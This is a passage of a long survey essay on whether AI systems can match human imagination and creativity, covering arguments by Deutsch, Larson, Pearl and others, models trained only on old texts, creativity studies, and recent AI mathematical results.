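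People make mistakes too. In Guo and colleagues' test, the human participants were wrong on about 6 per cent of the answers they were sure of, although the questions were about everyday matters and reviewers had removed the doubtful ones. Offices and hospitals cope with human error through second signatures, checklists and audits, and the same measures can help machines. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 37 per cent of the time. If a checker catches nine out of ten mistakes and the system corrects them, that rises to 90 per cent.

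Checking works only if the checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Guo and colleagues found that when five or more models failed a question, typically 80 per cent of them failed for the same reason, even though the models came from different companies. Marcus's case is therefore strongest as a complaint about errors that are hard to predict and that many systems share, and the proofs add little to it.

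### New methods or additions?

It isn't always clear what counts as a new method. Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for five years even as they grew larger, and those trained only to predict text still do. Scores rose sharply once developers trained models to reason at length before answering. Critics of scaling can say that this took a new idea, and supporters can say that it was reinforcement learning added to the same kind of network. Both sides would probably agree with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

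Additions have closed the gap in adapting to unfamiliar puzzles with fixed rules, and they are narrowing the gap in understanding pictures. Tools and checkers also reduce errors, though they are unlikely to remove them all. Supporters of present methods can point out that sceptics considered several of these abilities out of reach until recently, and that all of them improved without a new kind of network. Sceptics can answer that companies make this progress one area at a time, wherever they have plenty of data and a way to check the answers, and that areas with neither will take much longer.

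Continual learning is the ability most likely to need a new method. Notes and summaries were enough for Astra to master a game within one session, but people build up skill over years, and no system has shown that it can do this from its own work. The optimists' best reply is that it may not have to, because a company could retrain its model every few weeks on what thousands of copies had learned, if customers allowed it to use their data. The other ability that may well need a new method is learning a physical skill from a few hours of practice, unless simulators or models like V-JEPA 2 can supply most of the experience.

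Even if a gap does require a new method, it may not delay progress for long. AI research consists largely of programming and experiments that a computer can score. Present systems are strongest at this kind of work, so they could help find the new method.

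## Imagination: whether a machine can think beyond its data

A machine could learn everything people know and still be unable to think of anything they don't. Critics often say that machines lack imagination, but people use that word for at least three abilities:

- Picturing something absent, such as an octopus playing the cello.
- Working out what would have happened if things had gone differently, for example whether a driver would have stopped in time at a lower speed.
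- Conjecturing an explanation that nobody has given before, as Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection.

Machines can clearly picture things. An image generator starts with random dots and uses the description to predict which parts are noise. It removes that noise, and repeats the process until a picture of the octopus is left. Its training data doesn't need to include a photograph of such a thing. World models do the same with moving scenes, and Dreamer 4 practised inside its own world model.

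Machines can also work out what would have happened if something had gone differently, provided they have the rules. A chess program can take back a losing move, try another and play on. Nobody has such rules for a marriage or a war, so a language model can only offer a plausible story about how one might have gone differently, as a historian would.

Most of the dispute is therefore about conjecture, and about "what if" questions where nobody has supplied the rules.

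### Deutsch on guessing explanations

David Deutsch's argument from universality implies that some program could do whatever a brain does, but he doesn't think the usual methods of AI will produce it. Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an essay from 2019, follows the philosopher Karl Popper. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Data don't contain explanations. Many explanations fit the same observations, and good ones often involve things nobody can observe directly, such as curved space-time.
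2. So a new explanation has to start as a guess, which people then improve by criticising and testing it.
3. The standards for judging guesses are ideas too, and people revise them along the way, so nobody can fix the goal of the search in advance.
4. AI developers choose a goal they can test and train a program to reach it.
5. So their method won't produce a program that creates explanations, and nobody knows a method that would.

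Deutsch says that Bayesian updating can't supply a missing hypothesis. A Bayesian gives each hypothesis a probability and raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence. Suppose an astronomer in 1880, puzzled by Mercury's orbit, thinks the cause is 70 per cent likely to be an unseen planet and 30 per cent likely to be a ring of dust. New evidence that is ten times as likely with dust as with a planet raises the probability of dust to 81 per cent. Both hypotheses are wrong, and the correct explanation, general relativity, isn't on the list. Its probability is therefore zero, and no evidence can raise it.

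In theory, the list could include every computable hypothesis from the start, as it does for the ideal agent AIXI, but no computer could work through them all. Guessing is therefore a search problem. Deutsch agrees, and his only objection is to the idea that the search has a predetermined objective. He contrasts this kind of search with chess engines, which have improved since Turing's 1948 design by concentrating more and more narrowly on moves likely to win. A person can prefer an interesting move to a winning one, or invent a new game.

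He isn't pessimistic about the long run. In the 2012 essay that the Oxford Martin School published in abridged form, he reasons that people can create explanations and apes can't, so the ability must come from the relatively few differences between their DNA. Perhaps a single idea is missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

The weakest step is the inference that a system with a fixed goal can't conjecture, and Deutsch's own account of human origins counts against it. He argues that prehistoric people hardly ever innovated, so natural selection can't have favoured innovation. Instead, it favoured people who were good at imitating complicated behaviour, which requires guessing what the other person is trying to do. On this account, the ability to conjecture was useful for imitation long before anyone used it for science. Training a language model to continue human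 text also rewards imitation. A process with a narrow criterion of success can evidently produce minds that choose their own goals, though this doesn't prove that language models have learned to conjecture. Deutsch wrote in 2019 that no AI could imitate with that kind of understanding.

Deutsch's position is also hard to test. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he thinks that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, and that nobody can test for general intelligence the way they test software. By that standard, a machine that solved a great problem because somebody asked it to might not qualify as generally intelligent, even though its solution would be just as useful to physicists.

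### Larson on inference to new hypotheses

The computer scientist Erik Larson makes a similar argument in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He bases it on the work of the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished three kinds of inference. Suppose you find your kitchen floor wet.

- Deduction applies a rule. If burst pipes make floors wet and a pipe has burst, the floor will be wet.
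- Induction generalises from cases. The floor has been dry every other morning, so it will probably be dry tomorrow.
- Abduction proposes a cause. A burst pipe would explain the water, so perhaps a pipe has burst. (Or the dog has knocked over its bowl.)

Larson's first premise is that no amount of deduction and induction can produce abduction. His second is that older AI programs automated deduction, while machine learning automates induction. His third is that both science and everyday understanding depend on abduction, which nobody knows how to program. He concludes that AI researchers have no known path to human-level intelligence, though he doesn't claim that such a path can't exist.

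Programs have long been able to choose the most likely explanation from a list, as in medical diagnosis, but Larson could fairly answer that somebody else wrote the list. Language models are a bigger problem for his argument, because a good chatbot told about the wet floor, the intact pipes and the dog will suggest the bowl without a list. It learned to do this by finding patterns in text, which Larson would call induction, so his first premise now looks false for everyday cases. It may still hold for hypotheses unlike any that people have written down, which are the ones Deutsch cares about too.

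### Pearl on "what if" questions

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, describes a ladder with three rungs in *The Book of Why* (2018), which he wrote with Dana Mackenzie. They are seeing what goes with what, predicting what an action would do, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. He argues as follows:

1. Observations show only which things occur together.
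2. Different causal models can produce exactly the same observations.
3. Those models can disagree about what an action would do, or would have done.
4. So a system needs a causal model to answer such questions, and observations alone can't supply one.

Suppose half of all patients choose to take a drug. Of those who take it, 80 per cent recover, compared with 40 per cent of the others. If patients chose more or less at random, the drug works, and giving it to everybody would bring recovery to 80 per cent. But perhaps the drug does nothing, and the patients who took it were the ones with mild cases, who recover 80 per cent of the time anyway. Then the recovery rate if everybody took it would be

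0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60 per cent

which is what it was before. A larger table of the same observations would not reveal which story is true.

A randomised trial would, because a coin toss rather than the patient would decide who got the drug. But even a trial doesn't settle what would have happened to one person. Suppose a trial confirms that 80 per cent of patients recover with the drug and 40 per cent without it, and Anna took the drug and recovered. If the drug never prevents a recovery, the 40 per cent who would recover without it are half of the 80 per cent who recover with it, so the chance that Anna would have recovered anyway is 50 per cent. If the drug prevents some recoveries as well as causing others, that chance can be as low as 25 per cent. The trial results are the same in both cases, so working out the chance also requires some knowledge of how the drug works.

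Pearl's argument is mathematically sound, but it applies only to a system that observes without acting. An agent that acts can run its own trials. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that any agent that keeps making good decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of them. That answers Pearl's objection for agents in games, simulators and laboratories. But the proof applies to a known set of variables, so it doesn't cover cases where the real cause is something nobody has thought to measure.

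Language models fall in between. They don't run trials during training on text, but the text contains reports of millions of trials that other people ran, along with explicit statements of what causes what. They can't easily learn the effects of their own actions from text, which Genewein and colleagues list among the open problems of present systems. For example, a model might learn to prescribe from the records of doctors who gave penicillin only to patients without an allergy, but be unable to see who is allergic. If the model itself writes "penicillin", it may then conclude that the patient has no allergy, since that was always true when a doctor wrote it. Genewein and colleagues note that newer models have improved on this and related problems, and it is unclear whether the improvement will continue.

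### The case of powered flight

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg apply the objection to a historical case in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024).

1. An AI system's predictions reflect the evidence and opinions in its training data.
2. In about 1900, most of the evidence and expert opinion was against powered human flight. Attempts had failed, pioneers had died, and the scientist Joseph LeConte had argued that nothing much heavier than the largest flying birds could take off.
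3. So a system trained on that evidence would have predicted that powered flight was impossible.
4. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 because they had a theory of what flight required, which told them what problems to solve and what experiments to do.
5. So prediction from data can't replace human theorising.

The prediction in the third step is plausible, but it would not have distinguished the machine from the inventors. In 1908 Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, yet he kept working on wings. The written record of 1900 also contained a good deal of encouraging evidence, including reports of Otto Lilienthal's glider flights and of an unpiloted steam-powered model that Samuel Langley had flown for over half a mile. A language model can take up a minority view if someone asks it what would have to be true for that view to be right.

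The stronger part of Felin and Holweg's argument concerns the Wright brothers' experiments. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated from published figures. They built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 small wings, and found that the standard figure for air pressure was about 50 per cent too high. A system that could learn only from existing text would have learned the wrong figure. So Felin and Holweg have a strong case against such systems, but a much weaker one against an AI agent that can run wind tunnel experiments.

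### The abstraction barrier

Before anybody can test a theory, they need concepts to state it in. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier", an idea that comes from one of them, Alexander Lerchner. His argument has three steps:

1. Computers manipulate symbols, and somebody has to connect the symbols to the physical world.
2. Only an agent that experiences the world can make that connection, and so discover basic concepts that are really new.
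3. Today's AI systems learn mostly from text, in which people have already done this work. They can recombine human concepts but may be unable to add to them.

If this is right, current models do so well on tests because the tests stay within what people already understand. Progress might then slow as the models reach the limits of that understanding.

To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models are, all of it written before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

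How far might it get? Suppose its texts end in 1680, seven years before Newton's *Principia*. They would include Kepler's law that the square of a planet's period, T², is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun, r³. They would also include Christiaan Huygens's work on circular motion, which gives the acceleration of a body moving in a circle as

a = 4π²r / T²

Replacing T² with r³ makes the acceleration proportional to 1/r², which is Newton's law of how gravity weakens with distance. The model could then check this law against the moon. The moon is 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are, so its acceleration should be 1/3,600 of a falling apple's, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. Its orbit gives the same figure. A good language model could do this algebra. Thinking of the moon and the apple as the same kind of case is harder, but Robert Hooke and others were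 already close to that idea.

General relativity, by contrast, grew out of nineteenth-century experiments on electricity and light, and no mind can deduce their results from the books of 1680. Newton didn't find the theory, and people took more than two centuries to reach it, collecting a great deal of new evidence on the way. So the thought experiment shows that old texts aren't enough for either people or machines to discover relativity.

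Genewein and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence may have to form concepts from raw measurements and test them against the world, in which case its progress would depend partly on how fast experiments go. This conclusion doesn't depend on Lerchner's second step. They add that even if individual systems stalled near human level, large groups of them might still go well beyond it.

### Chess concepts that nobody taught

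AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games or advice, is a possible counterexample to the claim that only an experiencing agent can form new concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its network for ideas that chess players didn't already have.

They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, written as a list of numbers, v. When AlphaZero chooses a move, its search finds a good continuation and some worse ones. If z⁺ is the network's activity along the good continuation and z⁻ its activity along a worse one, the team looked for a v such that

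v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

The dot stands for multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, so the formula means that the concept is more present where play is better. The team then discarded most candidates. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and use it in new positions, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between people.

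Four leading grandmasters then tried positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions. All four improved. The sample was small, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the exercise. But the results suggest that the network had formed ideas that people could use and that were new to some of the world's best players.

This is good evidence against the strong form of the barrier, unless one says that AlphaZero experiences chess. But the evidence covers only a closed domain. AlphaZero had the rules from the start, so it never had to work out what there was to think about.

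*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), by Pablo Lemos and colleagues, reports a similar case in physics. A neural network learned to predict 30 years of motion in the solar system, and a second program extracted Newton's law of gravitation from the network. The programs weren't given the law or the masses of the planets. But the team had built in two of Newton's laws of motion, and with them the concept of force, which Genewein and colleagues say current models can't discover from scratch.

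Machines can also form concepts from raw images. In 2012, a Google network trained only on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos developed a unit that responded to cats' faces. But people already had the concept of a cat. Forming a basic new scientific concept from raw measurements in an open domain is harder, and no machine has clearly been shown to do it.

### Hassabis's Einstein test

*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Hassabis asking whether a system that can play Go could have invented the game, or come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. In February 2026 he proposed a more precise test, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it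 could, Hassabis would call it AGI.

This is much fairer than starting before Newton, because most of the ingredients were in print by 1911. They included special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces, and Einstein's idea from 1907 that a person in a falling lift can't feel gravity. The system could even check its answer without a new experiment. General relativity predicts that a planet's orbit turns on each lap by an angle of

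6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance from the sun (strictly, half the long axis of its orbit) and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 5.0 × 10^−7 radians a lap. Mercury completes 415 laps a century, which adds up to the 43 arcseconds that astronomers had been unable to explain.

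A machine that only repeated its sources would also be easy to detect. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, but his finished theory gives about twice as much. If the machine's sources contained only the 1911 prediction, it would repeat the smaller figure.

The test is far too strict as a definition of human-level AI, since almost every person who has ever lived would fail it. But few tests would better show whether a machine can conjecture a deep new explanation, provided that its training data contains nothing from after 1911.

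### Models that learned only from old texts

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to forget everything after a certain year, such as 1911, doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when its connection to the question is indirect. So researchers have begun to train models from scratch on old books and newspapers. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained one such model, Talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It was the largest such model they knew of when they released it (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

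In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained another model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens and compared it with earlier models. They gave the models multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren and asked them to date and explain events from before their training cutoffs.

| Model | Last year of its texts | Parameters | Easy science questions right | Events recalled correctly |
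|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 33.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, for comparison | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | not tested |

Guessing would get about 25 per cent of the science questions right, so these models are still far below the level of a physicist. Part of their difficulty comes from the modern wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a separate test of common sense in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while Qwen's fell from 66 to 54.

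Levine and colleagues propose testing models on inventions made after their training cutoffs, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. They have reported a simpler experiment, in which models with no knowledge of digital computers saw a few short Python programs and then had 100 attempts at writing each new one. The larger models did slightly better, but all their correct programs were one-liners or small changes to an example. In the best case, Talkie saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus, which took it only one character beyond its data.

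Talkie's predictions fit Felin and Holweg's expectations better. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model describes a future of steamships and railways and calls a second world war unlikely. Many people in 1930 would have made much the same predictions.

The closest thing to the Einstein test so far uses GPT-1900, which its developer, Michael Hla, trained on 22 billion tokens. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version he trained by reinforcement learning to explain experiments that nineteenth-century physics couldn't, such as light knocking electrons out of metal. That version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher. This is far from discovering relativity. Someone who knew how physics turned out also chose the experiments, which is a large hint, since physicists in 1900 didn't know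 which of their puzzles would overturn the theory. A related model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens from a period ending just before special relativity.

### Leaks, and the shortage of old text

Keeping later text out of the training data is surprisingly difficult. An earlier version of Talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has learned some details of the Second World War that it rates as unlikely. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to library records that give only the year in which a journal began, so later volumes of old journals were included. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says that the standard GPT-1900 was also trained on some later text, which is why its developer made a stricter version.

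Leaks were rare in Luo and colleagues' tests, affecting at most 0.9 per cent of later events for any model. But a single leaked physics textbook could invalidate an Einstein test. Researchers often check a cutoff by measuring whether the model assigns lower probability to later events than to earlier ones. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, warns that this check isn't conclusive, because models of old texts showed this drop whether or not their texts ended at the supposed cutoff.

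Failure would be hard to interpret too. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Talkie's training took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 25,000 times less than Grok 4's. A model also learns less from old text, because the software that reads scanned pages makes so many mistakes. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, training on raw scanned text was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent.

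Developers also can't simply make the models as large as modern ones. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931. Training on a trillion tokens four times, with 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of Grok 4's computation, and there is less text from before 1911. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems could add computation without needing more old text, if the problems' writers could keep modern ideas out of them. A success on Hassabis's test would therefore be strong evidence that a machine can think beyond its data, but a failure in the next few years would be little evidence of what the largest models can do.

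### Does human imagination go beyond recombination?

Perhaps people don't create concepts from nothing either. Einstein built general relativity from his own idea about falling, Riemann's geometry, and a branch of mathematics that his friend Marcel Grossmann found for him. Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus on population before they thought of natural selection. The Wright brothers made bicycles, and they saw that an aeroplane would also be unstable and need constant steering.

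This reply applies outside closed domains, unlike the examples from chess and orbits. It weakens the abstraction barrier because recombining human concepts is no longer obviously inferior to what scientists do. A defender of the barrier can answer that none of the ingredients contains the idea that "gravity is the curvature of space-time", and that somebody had to see why they belonged together. There are about 166 million ways to choose three ideas from a thousand, and nearly all of them are useless.

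In 1912 Einstein wrote down equations close to the final ones of general relativity, but he rejected them and published different ones the next year. When he and his friend Michele Besso used the published equations to calculate the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, they got 18 arcseconds a century instead of the observed 43, and he kept the theory for another two years. A computer could test thousands of candidate equations against Mercury's orbit in the time that calculation took. That would help only if a good candidate were among them, and no model trained on old texts has yet produced one.

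## Creativity: whether machines produce new and valuable ideas

Psychologists usually define a creative idea as one that is both new and valuable, because novelty alone is easy to produce. A program that picks ten English words at random will almost certainly write a list that nobody has written before, but the list will be useless. A faithful copy of a good recipe doesn't meet the definition either, because it isn't new.

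In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A child who works out for herself that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees is creative in the first sense, even though people have known this for over two thousand years. The first sense is hard to apply to a language model, because an idea that seems original may come from an obscure page in its training text. To surpass people, a machine would need ideas that are new in history.

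### Boden's three kinds

Boden divides creativity into three kinds.

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system.
- Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted set of rules. Bach did this in *The Well-Tempered Clavier*, which has a prelude and fugue in every major and minor key.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that the old ones excluded. For two thousand years, geometers assumed with Euclid that only one line through a given point can run parallel to another line. In the nineteenth century some of them dropped the assumption and found consistent new geometries, in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees.

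Programs can do something that resembles each of these. A chatbot can turn tax law into a sea shanty, and AlphaZero explored chess more thoroughly than any person has. A program can also change the rules of chess, such as by letting pawns move backwards. But most combinations are silly, most chess moves are bad, and nearly all new rules make a worse game, so a creative system has to tell the few good results from the rest. Boden wrote in 1998 that the two main bottlenecks for creative programs were acquiring expert knowledge and judging their own results. Language models have since absorbed a great deal of expert knowledge, so judgement is now the harder part.

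### Move 37

Go players learn that stones on the third line from the edge are good for taking territory and stones on the fourth line for building influence towards the centre. In the second game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a stone on the fifth line (move 37), diagonally above one of Lee's. This seemed to give Lee the territory underneath, and a professional commentator wondered if it was a mistake. AlphaGo's network, trained on human games, estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play there. AlphaGo still chose the move after searching ahead, and it won the game.

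The move was clearly new in the sense that matters, because it went against what experts taught. Reaching a new position wouldn't be enough, since almost every game of Go does that. The move was probably valuable too, though winning a game doesn't prove that any one move in it was good. Lee said afterwards that the move had convinced him AlphaGo was creative. Three days after that game, he won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had also rated at about 1 in 10,000.

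Move 37 was exploratory because it kept to the rules of Go, but it broke the conventions of human players, which have since changed. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, and found that their decisions became better and more novel after superhuman programs appeared. So a machine that explored moves within fixed rules helped to change how people play. It did not need originality as a goal, because it could evaluate moves by whether they led to wins.

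### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, who studies creativity at the University of South Australia, argued in 2025 that language models have a mathematical limit. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, reports the conclusion that they can be about as creative as an amateur. The argument multiplies two quantities, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

C = E × N

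C is creativity, E is effectiveness and N is novelty. A language model writes by choosing likely words. After "the cat sat on the", the word "mat" is likely, so it fits well but isn't new, while "parliament" is new but hardly fits. Cropley assumes that whatever a model gains in one quantity it loses in the other, so N = 1 − E and

C = E × (1 − E)

C is 0.09 when E is either 0.1 or 0.9, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when E is 0.5. ScienceBlog's *Why Machines Can't Match Our Wildest Ideas* describes this maximum as the threshold of rising above amateur work. The University of South Australia (2025) announced that existing language models will therefore never rival the most creative people.

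The algebra is right, but the result depends entirely on the assumption that novelty and effectiveness trade off exactly. If the trade-off were a little gentler, with N = 1 − E², the maximum would be 0.385. If there were no trade-off, it would be 1. The same algebra would apply to a person whose more unusual ideas tended to work less well. The blog Scifolio (2025) similarly argues that the proof holds only under specific assumptions and "may be more metaphor than destiny".

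Three facts count against the assumption. First, probability doesn't measure quality. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. If we used that figure as the move's effectiveness, its creativity score would be about 0.0001, the same as for a blunder that people play equally rarely. Second, a trade-off in choosing single words doesn't carry over to whole texts. A proof of 1,000 words, each of which the model thought 90 per cent likely, has a probability of about 10^−46, so it can be entirely new without containing a surprising word. Third, reinforcement learning makes answers more likely because they scored well, even if they were rare in human writing.

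Cropley's argument describes a real tendency in models that only predict text. Developers can make such a model choose unlikely words more often, but then it also produces more nonsense. Experiments are needed to determine how creative models are in practice.

### Tests of creative thinking

Psychologists often measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In the Divergent Association Task, people name ten nouns that are as unlike one another as possible. A computer takes seven valid ones and measures how far apart in meaning the words in each of the 21 pairs are, based on which words they tend to appear near in ordinary text. The score is the average distance multiplied by 100. "Cat, dog, hamster" would score low and "cat, thunder, mortgage" high.

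One large study compared language models with about 100,000 people on this test. GPT-4, the best of the models, beat the average person. But the more creative half of the participants outscored every model, and the top tenth did so by a wider margin, according to The Debrief's *AI can match average human creativity*. The models tested are now old, since GPT-4 came out in 2023.

Newer models might well do better, but it isn't clear how much that would matter. A short program with a dictionary and the table of distances could search for seven words extremely far apart and beat everyone. The test is useful for people because those who do well on it tend to do well on other creative tasks, and that link may not hold for machines. Studies that test for usable ideas are a little more informative, but their results conflict. PsyPost's *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative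 idea generation* describes an analysis that pooled many of these studies and cast doubt on the advantages some had found for AI.

### A thousand chatbots with the same idea

A clearer weakness of language models is how similar their ideas are. Axios' *Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Of the ideas from those who used ChatGPT, 94 per cent shared overlapping concepts. A chatbot can produce more ideas than any person, but a group of people produces a wider range. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that working with AI made people's ideas somewhat more creative but much less diverse.

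Using several models adds less variety than one might hope. *Artificial Hivemind*, by Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), collected 26,000 open-ended requests like those people send to chatbots. In one test, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. Most of this similarity probably arises because companies train their models on much the same text and reward similar answers. The result fits the finding by Guo and colleagues that models from different companies tend to fail picture questions for the same reason.

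Sameness matters because finding a very good idea usually takes many different attempts. If each idea has a 1 per cent chance of being excellent, a hundred independent ideas have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one that is. If the hundred are five ideas in different words, the chance is 5 per cent. This doesn't matter to a person who wants one decent slogan, but a scientific field would suffer greatly if everybody in it followed the same suggestion.

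### Research ideas, before and after the work

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared a language model's ideas with those of 49 researchers who study language models. A program rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide where they came from, and 79 experts then rated them from 1 to 10.

| | Researchers' ideas | AI's ideas | AI's ideas, chosen by a person |
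|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The difference in novelty was statistically significant. But most of the researchers had come up with their idea for the study and didn't consider it among their best. The model also produced only 200 distinct ideas out of 4,000 on a topic. Ideas that a person had picked from the model's list scored highest overall, which suggests that the model was worse at choosing ideas than at generating them.

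In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested the ideas by assigning them at random to 43 researchers. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out one idea and wrote a short paper about it, which other experts reviewed. The AI's ideas fell significantly more than the human ideas in their scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, which left the human ideas ahead on many measures. The reviewers in the first study had therefore probably mistaken ideas that sounded good for ideas that would work. A model trained on human text and human approval would be good at producing ideas that sound good.

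These studies used models from 2024. A 2026 benchmark called TasteVal, which Clark describes, tests a related skill in much newer ones. It sets eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data, and measures how well a model designs a series of experiments and draws conclusions from them. It compares models with 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed the experts by a margin equivalent, on the benchmark's scale, to a 2.3-fold gain in computing power, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small. At the start of 2026, Clark had written that AI had not yet shown creativity in a major, transformative way. By October, this benchmark and the results in mathematics had led him to revise that view.

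TasteVal sets the problem in advance, however, and its experiments have measurable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tried something closer to real research. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same result. Two cases is a small sample, and people who have already answered a question may be hard to please with a different answer. Still, as in the studies of ideas, the agents could do the parts with a clear test of success but fell short where somebody had to judge what was worth finding out.

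### Discoveries with a built-in check

The best evidence of machine creativity comes from problems where a computer can judge the results. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the models then modify the best ones. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about three-quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time.

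AlphaEvolve found a new method for multiplying two 4-by-4 grids of numbers, an operation that computers do constantly. The obvious method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's method from 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Programs can treat a larger grid as a 4-by-4 grid of smaller grids and apply the method repeatedly, so the saving compounds. A 1,024-by-1,024 grid needs five rounds, which take about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, since (48/49)^5 is about 0.90. Anyone can check the method by multiplying it out. The result is a clear case of exploratory creativity, though people chose the problem and wrote the evaluator.

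Lists of successes can mislead, because companies seldom announce failures. In *Terence Tao*, Patel discusses this selection bias with the mathematician Terence Tao. Testing a model on a fixed set of problems with a fixed budget is a better guide. Epoch AI's FrontierMath includes 68 problems from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who left over a thousand, many still unsolved. In a fixed-budget run, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or about 3 per cent. At that rate, trying a thousand such problems would produce about 30 widely reported solutions and 970 failures that few people would hear about.

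In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, all produced by one unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. The company said the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web. Human experts have to check those, and a model can write papers much faster than experts can read them.

### The Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems. By the summer of 2026, people had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. AI systems then produced proofs or partial proofs for three more within three months. The table shows the state of each in late November, based mainly on Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* and *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics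 is trustworthy*.

| Claim | Length | Outside checks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | 166 pages, plus Lean code | The code runs, and experts think the result is correct | The code and the written paper don't match |
| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI, October) | 1,147 pages, plus about 1 million lines of Lean | Five physicists whom OpenAI chose accept it | The written proof is unpublished, and half of Clay's problem remains open |
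| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, November) | 17 million lines of Lean | Lean specialists certify it | There is no full written version |
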